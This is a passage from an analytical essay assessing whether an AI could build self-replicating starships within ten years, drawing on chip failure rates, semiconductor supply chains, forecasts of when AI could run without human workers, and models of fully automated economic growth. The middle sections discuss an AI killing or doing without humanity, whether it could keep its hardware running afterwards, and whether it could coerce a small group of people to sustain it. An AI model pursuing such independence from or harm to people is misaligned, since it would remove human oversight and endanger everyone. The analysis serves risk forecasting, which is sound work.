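Once the first receiver is working, further minds can follow at the speed of light for the price of the electricity, as Scheffer described. If several stars have stations, each can pass messages on, and a new station needs to reach only its nearest neighbours, as Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) notes. Relaying also saves energy, because the energy needed per bit rises with the square of the distance. With the same antennas, ten hops of 5 light-years take a tenth of the energy of a single hop of 50.

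Scheffer's young society can join a galactic civilisation so cheaply because that civilisation has already built receivers. A signal cannot establish the first site where there is no receiver, however fast or cheap the transmission is. An AI on Earth could certainly start transmitting itself within the claim's ten years, but it would have no known receiver to aim at, so the claim depends on its spacecraft.

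## Whether AI could keep its hardware running without people

Building a starship would take years, and the ten-year claim holds only if the computers directing the work keep running throughout. People already keep data centres running for years, so this is easy as long as they continue. An AI that had lost its human workers, or wanted to be rid of them, would have to power, cool and repair its own hardware, and eventually make new chips.

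### What wears out in a data centre

A data centre needs constant electricity and cooling. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its engineers judged 960 watts per chip the most efficient setting, at which the chips alone draw about 80 megawatts. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which pumps and fans have to carry away.

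Chips also fail often enough that operators plan for it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training a model on up to 16,384 chips. Both figures work out to roughly 0.2 failures per chip per year. Permanent failures are much rarer, because a restart fixes many of these faults, and software can trigger a restart with nobody in the building.

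Fixing other faults requires physically handling the hardware. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 interview that about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, have to be removed after installation. Some work once a technician plugs them back in, but others go back to Nvidia or its partners. The optical connectors between machines are even less reliable, and technicians unplug and clean them throughout a cluster's life.

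Estimates of how many chips fail for good vary widely. The computer scientist David Bader estimates that about 9% fail each year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors, according to *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025). *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on reusing old chips, uses a much lower rate from the Titan supercomputer, where about 90% survived five years. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher rates of hardware failure, 2–5% a month, in IBM's clusters, where many failures needed repair by the manufacturer. The table applies each rate to a data centre where nobody repairs or replaces anything.

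| Failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (Titan) | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 9% a year (Bader) | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high end) | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

The IBM rows probably underestimate how long chips would last, because they count every hardware fault as permanent. All four rows assume a constant failure rate, although old hardware may well fail faster.

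AI chips probably last longer than the three-year maximum often claimed. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that claim to an anonymous Google employee, probably speaking in a paid interview. He points out that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but an AI with no competitors could keep the old ones.

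Chip life depends heavily on cooling. In Titan's cabinets, more than 90% of the chips nearest the cold air survived six years, compared with a little over 60% of those farthest from it. Across the whole machine, *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that 4,220 of 19,319 chips (22%) suffered one of two serious faults. If the cooling deteriorated for lack of maintenance, the chips would presumably fail sooner than these figures suggest.

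Stored copies are safer. The storage company Backblaze lost about 1.5% of its hard drives a year between 2023 and 2026, according to *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026). Backblaze splits each file into 20 pieces, any 17 of which can restore it, and software can rebuild lost pieces on drives that still work.

On these numbers, a large AI could probably run for a decade on its existing chips and drives, though with less and less capacity. The systems around the chips look more fragile. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, tracked a cluster of 1,168 chips at the University of Illinois for 855 days. All eight system-wide outages began outside the chips, with network and file-system faults, maintenance, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

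### Following a replacement chip back to the mine

The AI would need new chips to grow or to last much longer than its present hardware. The last stage of making a chip is packaging, in which a plant joins the processor to its memory. *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (bne IntelliNews) describes advanced packaging as a bottleneck for AI chips, and TSMC plans a training base for packaging engineers in Kaohsiung. Patel considers packaging simple compared with the stage before it.

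That earlier stage is fabrication, which builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced kind, 6,000 of an older kind and 170,000 for memory, and that each goes through thousands of steps. Machines do nearly all the carrying. According to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026), an overhead system at TSMC's plant in Arizona moves the wafers in some 700 sealed pods, but the site still has about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff.

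According to TSMC's recruitment page, the company's equipment engineers maintain its machines, diagnose faults and fix them. Applicants need a degree but no experience, so new hires presumably learn the particular machines on the job.

ASML's lithography machines print the circuits on chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of tin three times so that they give off extreme ultraviolet light, which about 18 mirrors direct through the machine. The wafer and the stencil that carries the pattern move quickly in opposite directions, and both must be positioned to within a nanometre. Patel calls the mirror-making "quite artisanal" and thinks that fewer than a thousand people do it at Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies the mirrors. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Making enough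 chips to draw a gigawatt of power takes about three and a half of these machines running for a year.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, traces the supply chain back to the specialised mines that produce quartz pure enough for chips. Every stage also needs buildings and electricity. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians among the workers needed to open any data centre. Patel's interviewer recalled that about 5,000 people had worked on a single 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas at its peak.

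An AI would need people least for chip design, because the work consists of thinking and its product is a file. Every other step in the supply chain requires somebody to handle physical objects.

### Why killing everyone could doom the AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"), the research group AI Impacts replies that if this happened in something like today's society, the AI would probably stop running too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Chips last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' heads. Only a few companies, scattered across the world, handle each step of the supply chain.

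The essay takes up four objections:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but says that the AI could not be confident without trying. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't settle the matter, since most people have such hands and still can't do most skilled jobs.
- It might practise first. But people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.
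- It might persuade or enslave the people with the right skills. It would then need all of them to cooperate, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.
- It might not care about surviving. In that case it probably has no long-term goals, and the usual reason for expecting it to seize power and kill everyone becomes weaker too. AI Impacts adds that some humans do commit murder-suicide, so the danger doesn't disappear.

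One commenter agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but complained that the essay never considers how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so overstates the difficulties "by failing to notice obvious partial mitigations". Others suggested that the AI might find a simpler way to make computers, or have enough automated industry to give it years to learn repair. One reader expected the quickest route to self-sufficiency "and galactic expansion" to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

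The failure rates above give the commenters a good deal of support. Suppose an AI controls a million chips, runs 10,000 and keeps the rest switched off as spares. At Bader's rate it loses 900 a year, and it can move the work of each failed chip to a spare over the network, with no physical repair. The 10,000 chips and their cooling need about 20 megawatts, which solar panels and batteries on the site could supply. Patel lists that combination among the ways data centres already get power without the grid. Such an AI might well last for years after the last human died, until it had no spare for a failed pump, inverter or network switch.

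However, the AI would have only a hundredth of its original chips and no factories. The workarounds help answer the claim that doing without people would be immediate suicide, but they are less useful for interstellar travel, which requires industry to grow. The essay's point about practice also still holds. To be sure it can rebuild its supply chain, an AI has to rebuild some of it where people can see.

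### When AI might manage without people

Cotra calls an AI that could do all of this "self-sufficient AI". This is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She gave it a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, according to a summary of a post from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

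The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. He debated Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in 2026. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

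Part of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra suspects that software limits them more than hardware does. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, so better software could make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing.

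Lee worries even more about reliability and the cost of repair. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out isn't worth buying, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate that growth if good robots existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production gets going, but said that reliability doesn't improve as predictably. Ten years earlier, Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Even after there is a working prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

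They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work beforehand, since automating it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by reading and by trial and error.

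Chip makers' practices support each of them in part. TSMC runs all its largest sites from one control system with standard recipes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, so much of its knowledge is already readable by software. Maintenance fits Lee's view better. A white paper by the trade association SEMI and two Korean industry bodies found that maintenance still relies heavily on workers' experience and manual work, much of which they record by hand. 아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"*, a Korean newspaper report on the paper, adds that machines differ so much between makers that there is no common standard for robots to follow. An AI could write down what the engineers know only while they were still there.

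I think Lee's strongest point, or at least the one that best fits the evidence from the plants, is about the last 1% of the work.

Companies find it cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it boxes than to buy a humanoid that does both. So robots take over 95 to 99% of a job, production grows, and people do the remaining tasks, which are scattered around the world. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from one broad course of training. She also mentions tiny, partly biological machines as an alternative to humanoid robots.

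### Counting the people an AI still needs

Cotra proposes to track how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take over could get by with a small group of people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

Cotra and Lee differ on how fast AI's need for human workers could fall. Cotra asked about an AI civilisation with millions of robots and only a few thousand humans, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thinks an AI could run a society by directing people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people tolerated it. But he expects it would need far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks left for humans are so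 varied and spread out.

To improve on guesses, Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and record what people and robots do at each stage. Reports from chip plants in 2026 fill in a little of that map:

- **Moving wafers.** People are barely present in the cleanrooms of the newest plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoids into its older plants over the next few years, for jobs such as loading wafers.
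- **Odd jobs.** Even highly automated plants need workers to unpack products and move materials between floors, as Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* explains.
- **Inspection.** Two four-legged robots at GlobalFoundries' Singapore site completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November, with a 99% success rate. The company will start testing a humanoid in early 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026).
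- **Maintenance.** Samsung set up a team in September to build robots for its chip plants, probably starting with equipment maintenance. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* describes the work as being at an early stage, with engineers still defining the robots' routes and collecting data.

The white paper on maintenance reports its publishers' summer 2025 survey of 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automating preventive maintenance to take 8.23 years, or until late 2033. That is a little over two years before Cotra's ten-year period ends, and the estimate covers only one kind of work in one of the best-funded parts of the chain. Her forecast could still be right if the other parts are automated at the same time, as she expects, or if AI has made the respondents' estimates out of date.

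Goldman Sachs estimates that about 760,000 more power and grid workers will be needed by 2030, and 207,000 of those jobs take three to four years of training (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't contradict Cotra's forecast, because a growing AI population can need more workers in total even if each copy needs fewer. But it does mean that any fall in the number she wants to track has not yet shown up in the power industry.

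Both forecasters said what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve, how many humanoids companies build, and whether automation spreads through the chain. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. Cheap, reliable ones would impress him even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but few robots were humanoid, he would take that as a sign that people were keeping their last 1%.

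In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for automating an industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. For the industries that make and power AI, adequacy is roughly the point at which no people are needed. A starship project would need much more, because an industry that can barely keep itself going has little to spare.

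Cotra's even-odds date for AI self-sufficiency is early 2036. If the ten-year period in the claim started at the end of 2026, that date would leave less than a year to build probes without people. To meet the deadline, an AI would have to become self-sufficient much earlier than she thinks likely, or rely on human workers and the industry they run for most of the decade.

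## How fast automated industry could grow on Earth

Even an AI that no longer needed human workers would have to build the mines, factories and power stations for a starship project. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. An economy growing at 5% a year would be only 1.6 times as large after ten years, so on that view the project would have to rely on roughly the industry that exists now.

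Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has probably made the most detailed case for much faster growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, he calculates that an economy in which machines do all the work could double its output about once a year with present-day production methods.

### An economy with two industries

Binder's data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described by such tables could grow.

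To see how the calculation works, suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine shops, and both use the same kind of machine, which needs no operator.

- A machine in a mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a shop builds two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel.
- One machine in five wears out each year.

If the economy has 100 machines and divides them equally between mills and shops, the mills make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, which the shops turn into 100 new machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 80. If growth continues at 80% a year and each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles every ln(2)/0.8 = 0.87 years, or about ten months. No other division of the machines gives faster growth, so 0.8 per year is this economy's von Neumann growth rate.

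An economy with the wrong mix of industries grows more slowly. With 90 machines in the steel mills and 10 in the machine shops, the shops build 20 machines a year, just enough to replace the ones that wear out. Steel piles up, and the number of machines doesn't grow until the owner moves some from the mills to the shops.

A shortage of workers has a similar effect. If each machine needed an operator and there were only 100 operators, the 80 extra machines would stand idle. Binder thinks today's economies reinvest so little because new factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

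With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the materials it uses up, D the equipment it needs to replace what wears out, and B the equipment it must have in place. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which all industries can grow together with nothing left over. In the example, with S tonnes of steel and M machines made per year, the equations are S = 10M and M = (0.2 + g)(S/20 + M/2), which give g = 0.8.

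### The estimate for the American economy

Binder used the 2017 US tables, divided into 398 industries, and added two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The growth rate depends on how many hours a week the factories run. In what he calls emergency utilisation, every plant runs around the clock, as in a war, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Output then grows at a rate of 0.788 per year, doubling every 10.6 months. At the hours American plants actually work, it doubles about every 15 months. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

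On these figures, replacing the workers adds little to the cost. Binder assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works almost without a break. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He also uses an estimate that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips could then replace more than 100 people, partly because each person works only about 2,000 hours a year.

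The plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000. Binder's table shows that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, lengthening the doubling time from under 11 months to a year and a half, although he writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. The lower rate is still far faster than any economy has grown, but a hundredfold rise in cost would presumably slow growth much more.

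In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

Economists studying full automation have reached a similar conclusion by other methods. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would "dramatically raise the growth rate". They add that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

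### Mines, power plants and building delays

The growth rate of 0.788 leaves out several things that would slow a real economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds them one at a time. At emergency utilisation, the results are:

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Doubled costs of mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
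| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Worsening metal ores should slow growth only slightly. The average copper ore mined has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now. Doubling the world's stock of equipment would lower that to around 0.37%, and a mine would then need about 1.4 times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, however, and iron, which matters more, would hardly get scarcer. Binder estimates that worsening ores would take only about 0.02 off the growth rate over the first several doublings.

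Oil is the exception, because people have already extracted about half of the recoverable supply, and the rest could not support an economy five times as large as today's. Coal could support one that large, but burning it would have catastrophic effects on the climate.

Switching to electricity slows growth more than the table suggests. Binder doubles mining and fuel costs to represent both poorer ores and a new power supply, and gets a growth rate of 0.70. When he models the power supply directly, using projected 2030 costs, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. Those rates mean doubling times of about a year and a half, before accounting for delays or consumption. Four hours of batteries would not last through a night, as Binder agreed when a reader pointed it out. The 14-month figure therefore seems too optimistic for an economy that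 stops burning fossil fuels.

Delays matter because an economy that doubles in ten months could more than double while its materials are tied up in a two-year building project. Because the materials arrive gradually, they wait on average about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The six-month wait implies about a year of construction, which is reasonable given that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days and most factories take one to two years. Raising the wait for buildings to two years, with no other corrections, would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

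How much people would consume is mostly guesswork. The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of saving, but Binder points out that countries and companies competing for power might reinvest far more. Suppose two countries start with equal output and each could grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output after two years.

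None of these rates includes new technology. In a later part of the series, Binder lets the model use production methods from American tables as old as 1947. Older factories used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output, which suits an economy where robots are cheap. The doubling time falls to between four and eight months when these methods are combined with better management, cheaper short-lived equipment, and the removal of offices and other things only human workers need. Binder is much less sure of these gains.

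### Starting from today's economy

The US economy resembles the example with too many machines in the mills. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services, but relatively little of the machinery and metal needed to build more industry. It would have to change its mix of industries before it could grow near the von Neumann rate.

Binder modelled this change with a simpler table of 71 industries. Electricity generation would double about four years after full automation, and again about two years later. Generation grows slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of equipment, whereas machinery and metal production start small and can expand much sooner. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because most are in use and much of the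 rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

During the boom, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so prices of physical goods would rise at first. Binder thinks more people might work in factories for a while.

### The assumption of full automation

The model assumes that machines can do all the work. Binder says current systems are "not close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He says he has tried and failed to automate his own job. He thinks economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right, but says this is a claim about technology rather than economics.

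He expects AGI to bring useful robots, because an AI that could do every remote job could also control machinery. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to operate. This is good evidence that a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it. It is weaker evidence of how long a cheap robot lasts before it needs repair, which was Lee's main worry.

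Binder also replies to the objection that some tasks will resist automation. He says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people who had done the other nineteen could switch to it. This assumes that people could move to where the remaining tasks are and learn them quickly. Lee expects those tasks to be scattered around the world, in which case growth would stall well before twentyfold.

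Governments could also ban the robots. Binder doubts a ban would last, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, and any country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years.

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, though the ten-year claim depends on full automation happening early.

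### From better-managed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to speed up even before robots can replace people. They divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, as in the scenario Cotra and Lee discussed. It also reorganises their factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could produce a one-time increase of about tenfold in physical output. They multiply three gains: a factor of two from bringing each worker up to the level of the best, a factor of three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and a factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

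The wage and productivity studies behind these numbers show large differences between workers and between firms. But firms also differ in location, prices and equipment, which advice can't change. Existing machines also limit how much factories can produce. In Binder's model, running every American plant 168 hours a week would roughly double the output of existing equipment, so a tenfold rise would need much faster machines or many more of them.

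The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a whole set of factories could do so together. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at around a year, and support it with two calculations:

- **Output of existing factories.** In 2022, US manufacturing produced new value equal to about half of its physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten this.
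- **Earnings of a robot.** A humanoid that works day and night, and twice as well as an average worker, does about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be very expensive, which moves the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering brings it back to about one.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the first method, which is a simpler version of his own method. They call the initial doubling time "a few years" at the end of their appendix. For comparison, they say that the world's number of robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years for periods.

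After that, growth speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times for the cost to halve. If robots followed the same pattern and began with a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. The doublings would become infinitely fast after six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to stop the process. Still, this acceleration is why a defender of the ten-year claim might not worry about a slow start. The calculation also assumes that factories, mines and power stations get cheaper as quickly as robots. Forethought warns that if any kind of equipment didn't, it could hold back the rest.

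The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the limit on how fast this industry could grow by looking at how fast living creatures reproduce, since small ones reproduce faster. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore put the shortest possible doubling time at days or weeks.

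Rats are an imperfect guide to industrial growth because they eat food that plants and other animals have already made. That food is something like von Neumann's reservoir of finished parts, and rats never have to smelt metal or make chips. Binder has estimated the limit on growth another way, by designing the lightest solar power system that could reproduce itself. It uses thin plastic film that lasts one year instead of panels that last 25, and he finds that it could double in ten days to a month. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about making robots and chips.

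### How many robots companies could build by 2030

The estimates so far begin with full automation. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), begins instead with existing factories and suppliers. It estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and mostly for research and marketing. Makers of robotic arms, an established industry, built about 570,000 and took eight years to double their output.

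A review of the parts in a typical humanoid robot found that high-precision reducers would run out first, while cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. Reducers are the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at each joint. A humanoid needs about six planetary gearboxes, one type of reducer, and the world makes around three million a year, so even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Each humanoid also needs four reducers of another type, and world output of two million a year sets the same limit. More suppliers could enter the market fairly easily, since making these gears takes far less precision than making chips and doesn't need a cleanroom.

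Factories take six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. To make ten million humanoid robots a year, companies would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas.

Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly production has grown in emergencies. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but the industry took four years to establish despite enormous government spending. Across the closest comparisons, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2.

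They then suppose that robots become extremely useful at the end of 2027. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider five to ten million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

These forecasts assume that people run everything, and leave out robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to matter only once companies have deployed a large number of them. Judging by their figures, the effect on final assembly would probably be small at first. Plants making ten million humanoids a year would need at most about 120,000 workers, equal to about 1% of the number of robots they make in a year. Labour is therefore one of the easier things to supply, and the robots would help more by building factories and making gears. The forecast is also fairly close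 to Binder's, in which the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years of full automation.

### Whether chips would hold everything back

Advanced chips are much harder to make than gears, and an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States thinks their production would grow slowly whatever AI could do. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the engineer imagines an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The industry expects its capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks this AI and capable humanoid robots would together raise that growth to only 16.8% to 18.2% over the next two or three years. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four.

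One argument for slow growth is that much of the work of building and running chip plants can't be hurried. ASML's lithography machines take seven to nine months to assemble and install. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and a batch of wafers can take months to pass through the plant. Engineers also have to learn from failures on real wafers, because a change at one step may cause defects hundreds of steps later and nobody can simulate this well enough. A leading plant therefore takes one to two years to get most of its chips working. Humanoid robots would add little, because these plants are already highly automated.

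The delays limit growth in different ways. If a plant takes four years to build, the first new one opens in four years, but a builder with enough money could start a hundred at once. The number of plants then depends on the supply of lithography machines, lenses and skilled people. The engineer describes today's suppliers and doesn't consider robots building many more factories to make those machines. The engineer also calls the growth estimate a guess.

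Chipmaking capacity grows slowly partly because chipmakers are cautious. Nvidia's chief executive has urged TSMC to double its most advanced capacity over the next decade, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. Even doubling in a decade would mean growth of only about 7% a year.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that the main limit over the next decade is a shortage of skilled people, whereas the Samsung engineer thinks training could solve it quickly. The paper considers a large expansion plausible but concludes that chip plants alone are unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. A shortage of people would slow an AI that depends on human workers, but Binder's model assumes there is no shortage.

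When readers of Binder's series raised the chip problem, he replied that they were asking how fast industry could grow from what exists today, while he had calculated how fast it could grow with the right mix of industries. He argued that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, so it could make up for long delays by building more chip plants. He added that he had not studied the question in detail, and that one of his broader industry categories might hide a shortage of chips. One reader answered that chips might limit growth at the fourth doubling even if they didn't at the first.

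A rough check supports Binder for the early years, if his figure for the brain is about right. One H100-equivalent could then control almost four robots around the clock. The roughly 31 million H100-equivalents that existed in mid-2026 could control about 115 million robots, more than his model needs in its first few years, although most of those chips are already used for other work. If a robot needed ten times as much computing power, the same chips could control fewer than 12 million, and the shortage would begin almost at once. Better software and chips would help. The computing power of new AI chips has recently grown far faster than chip plants' capacity, presumably because newer designs do more with each wafer and a larger share of wafers goes to AI chips.

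An economy that doubled every year would still eventually outgrow this supply unless chip production also doubled every year. The Samsung engineer gives good reasons to doubt that chip production could grow that fast soon, but they are based on present-day suppliers, so they don't show how fast a fully automated industry could build new ones.

### Doubling times and the ten-year deadline

The estimates cover an enormous range, partly because they measure the growth of different things.

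| What doubles | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Program copies, with computers to spare | 1 hour | Assumed transfer time |
| Program copies, once the computers are full | 9 months | Growth of AI computing capacity to mid-2026 |
| Humanoid robots made per year | 6 months | Denain and Rivière, 2022–2025 trend |
| Robots that make robots, at first | About 1 year | Forethought |
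| Robots that make robots, at the limit | Days or weeks | Forethought |
| A fully automated economy | 11 to 26 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
| Physical output today | A few decades | Binder |

The number of humanoid robots can grow faster than the economy only while they are a small part of it. Ten million humanoids at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, less than half of what five technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Robot makers can also draw on suppliers that already serve carmakers and other industries. Once robots use a large share of the world's metal and electricity, their number can't grow much faster than mining and electricity generation.

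For the ten-year claim, the date of full automation matters more than the exact growth rate. If machines could do all the work from the first day, electricity generation would reach four times its present level after about six years. If each later doubling took one to two years, generation would be 16 to 64 times its present level by the deadline, even without new technology. If full automation came halfway through the ten years, generation would only have about tripled by the deadline. If it came in early 2036, the date by which Cotra gives even odds of self-sufficient AI, generation would first double about three years after a deadline at the end of that year.

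## Building factories in space that can copy themselves

An automated economy on Earth could start from the mines, power stations and factories people have already built, but a von Neumann probe would have to start from the machines it carried. Engineers call the smallest workable set of such machines a seed factory. They have mostly designed seed factories for the Moon, where people could still send whatever the machines couldn't make.

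### How a small shortfall stops growth

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, test a factory's closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make, by asking whether its output equals or exceeds everything it consists of and needs. If a system has mass m and closure c, then:

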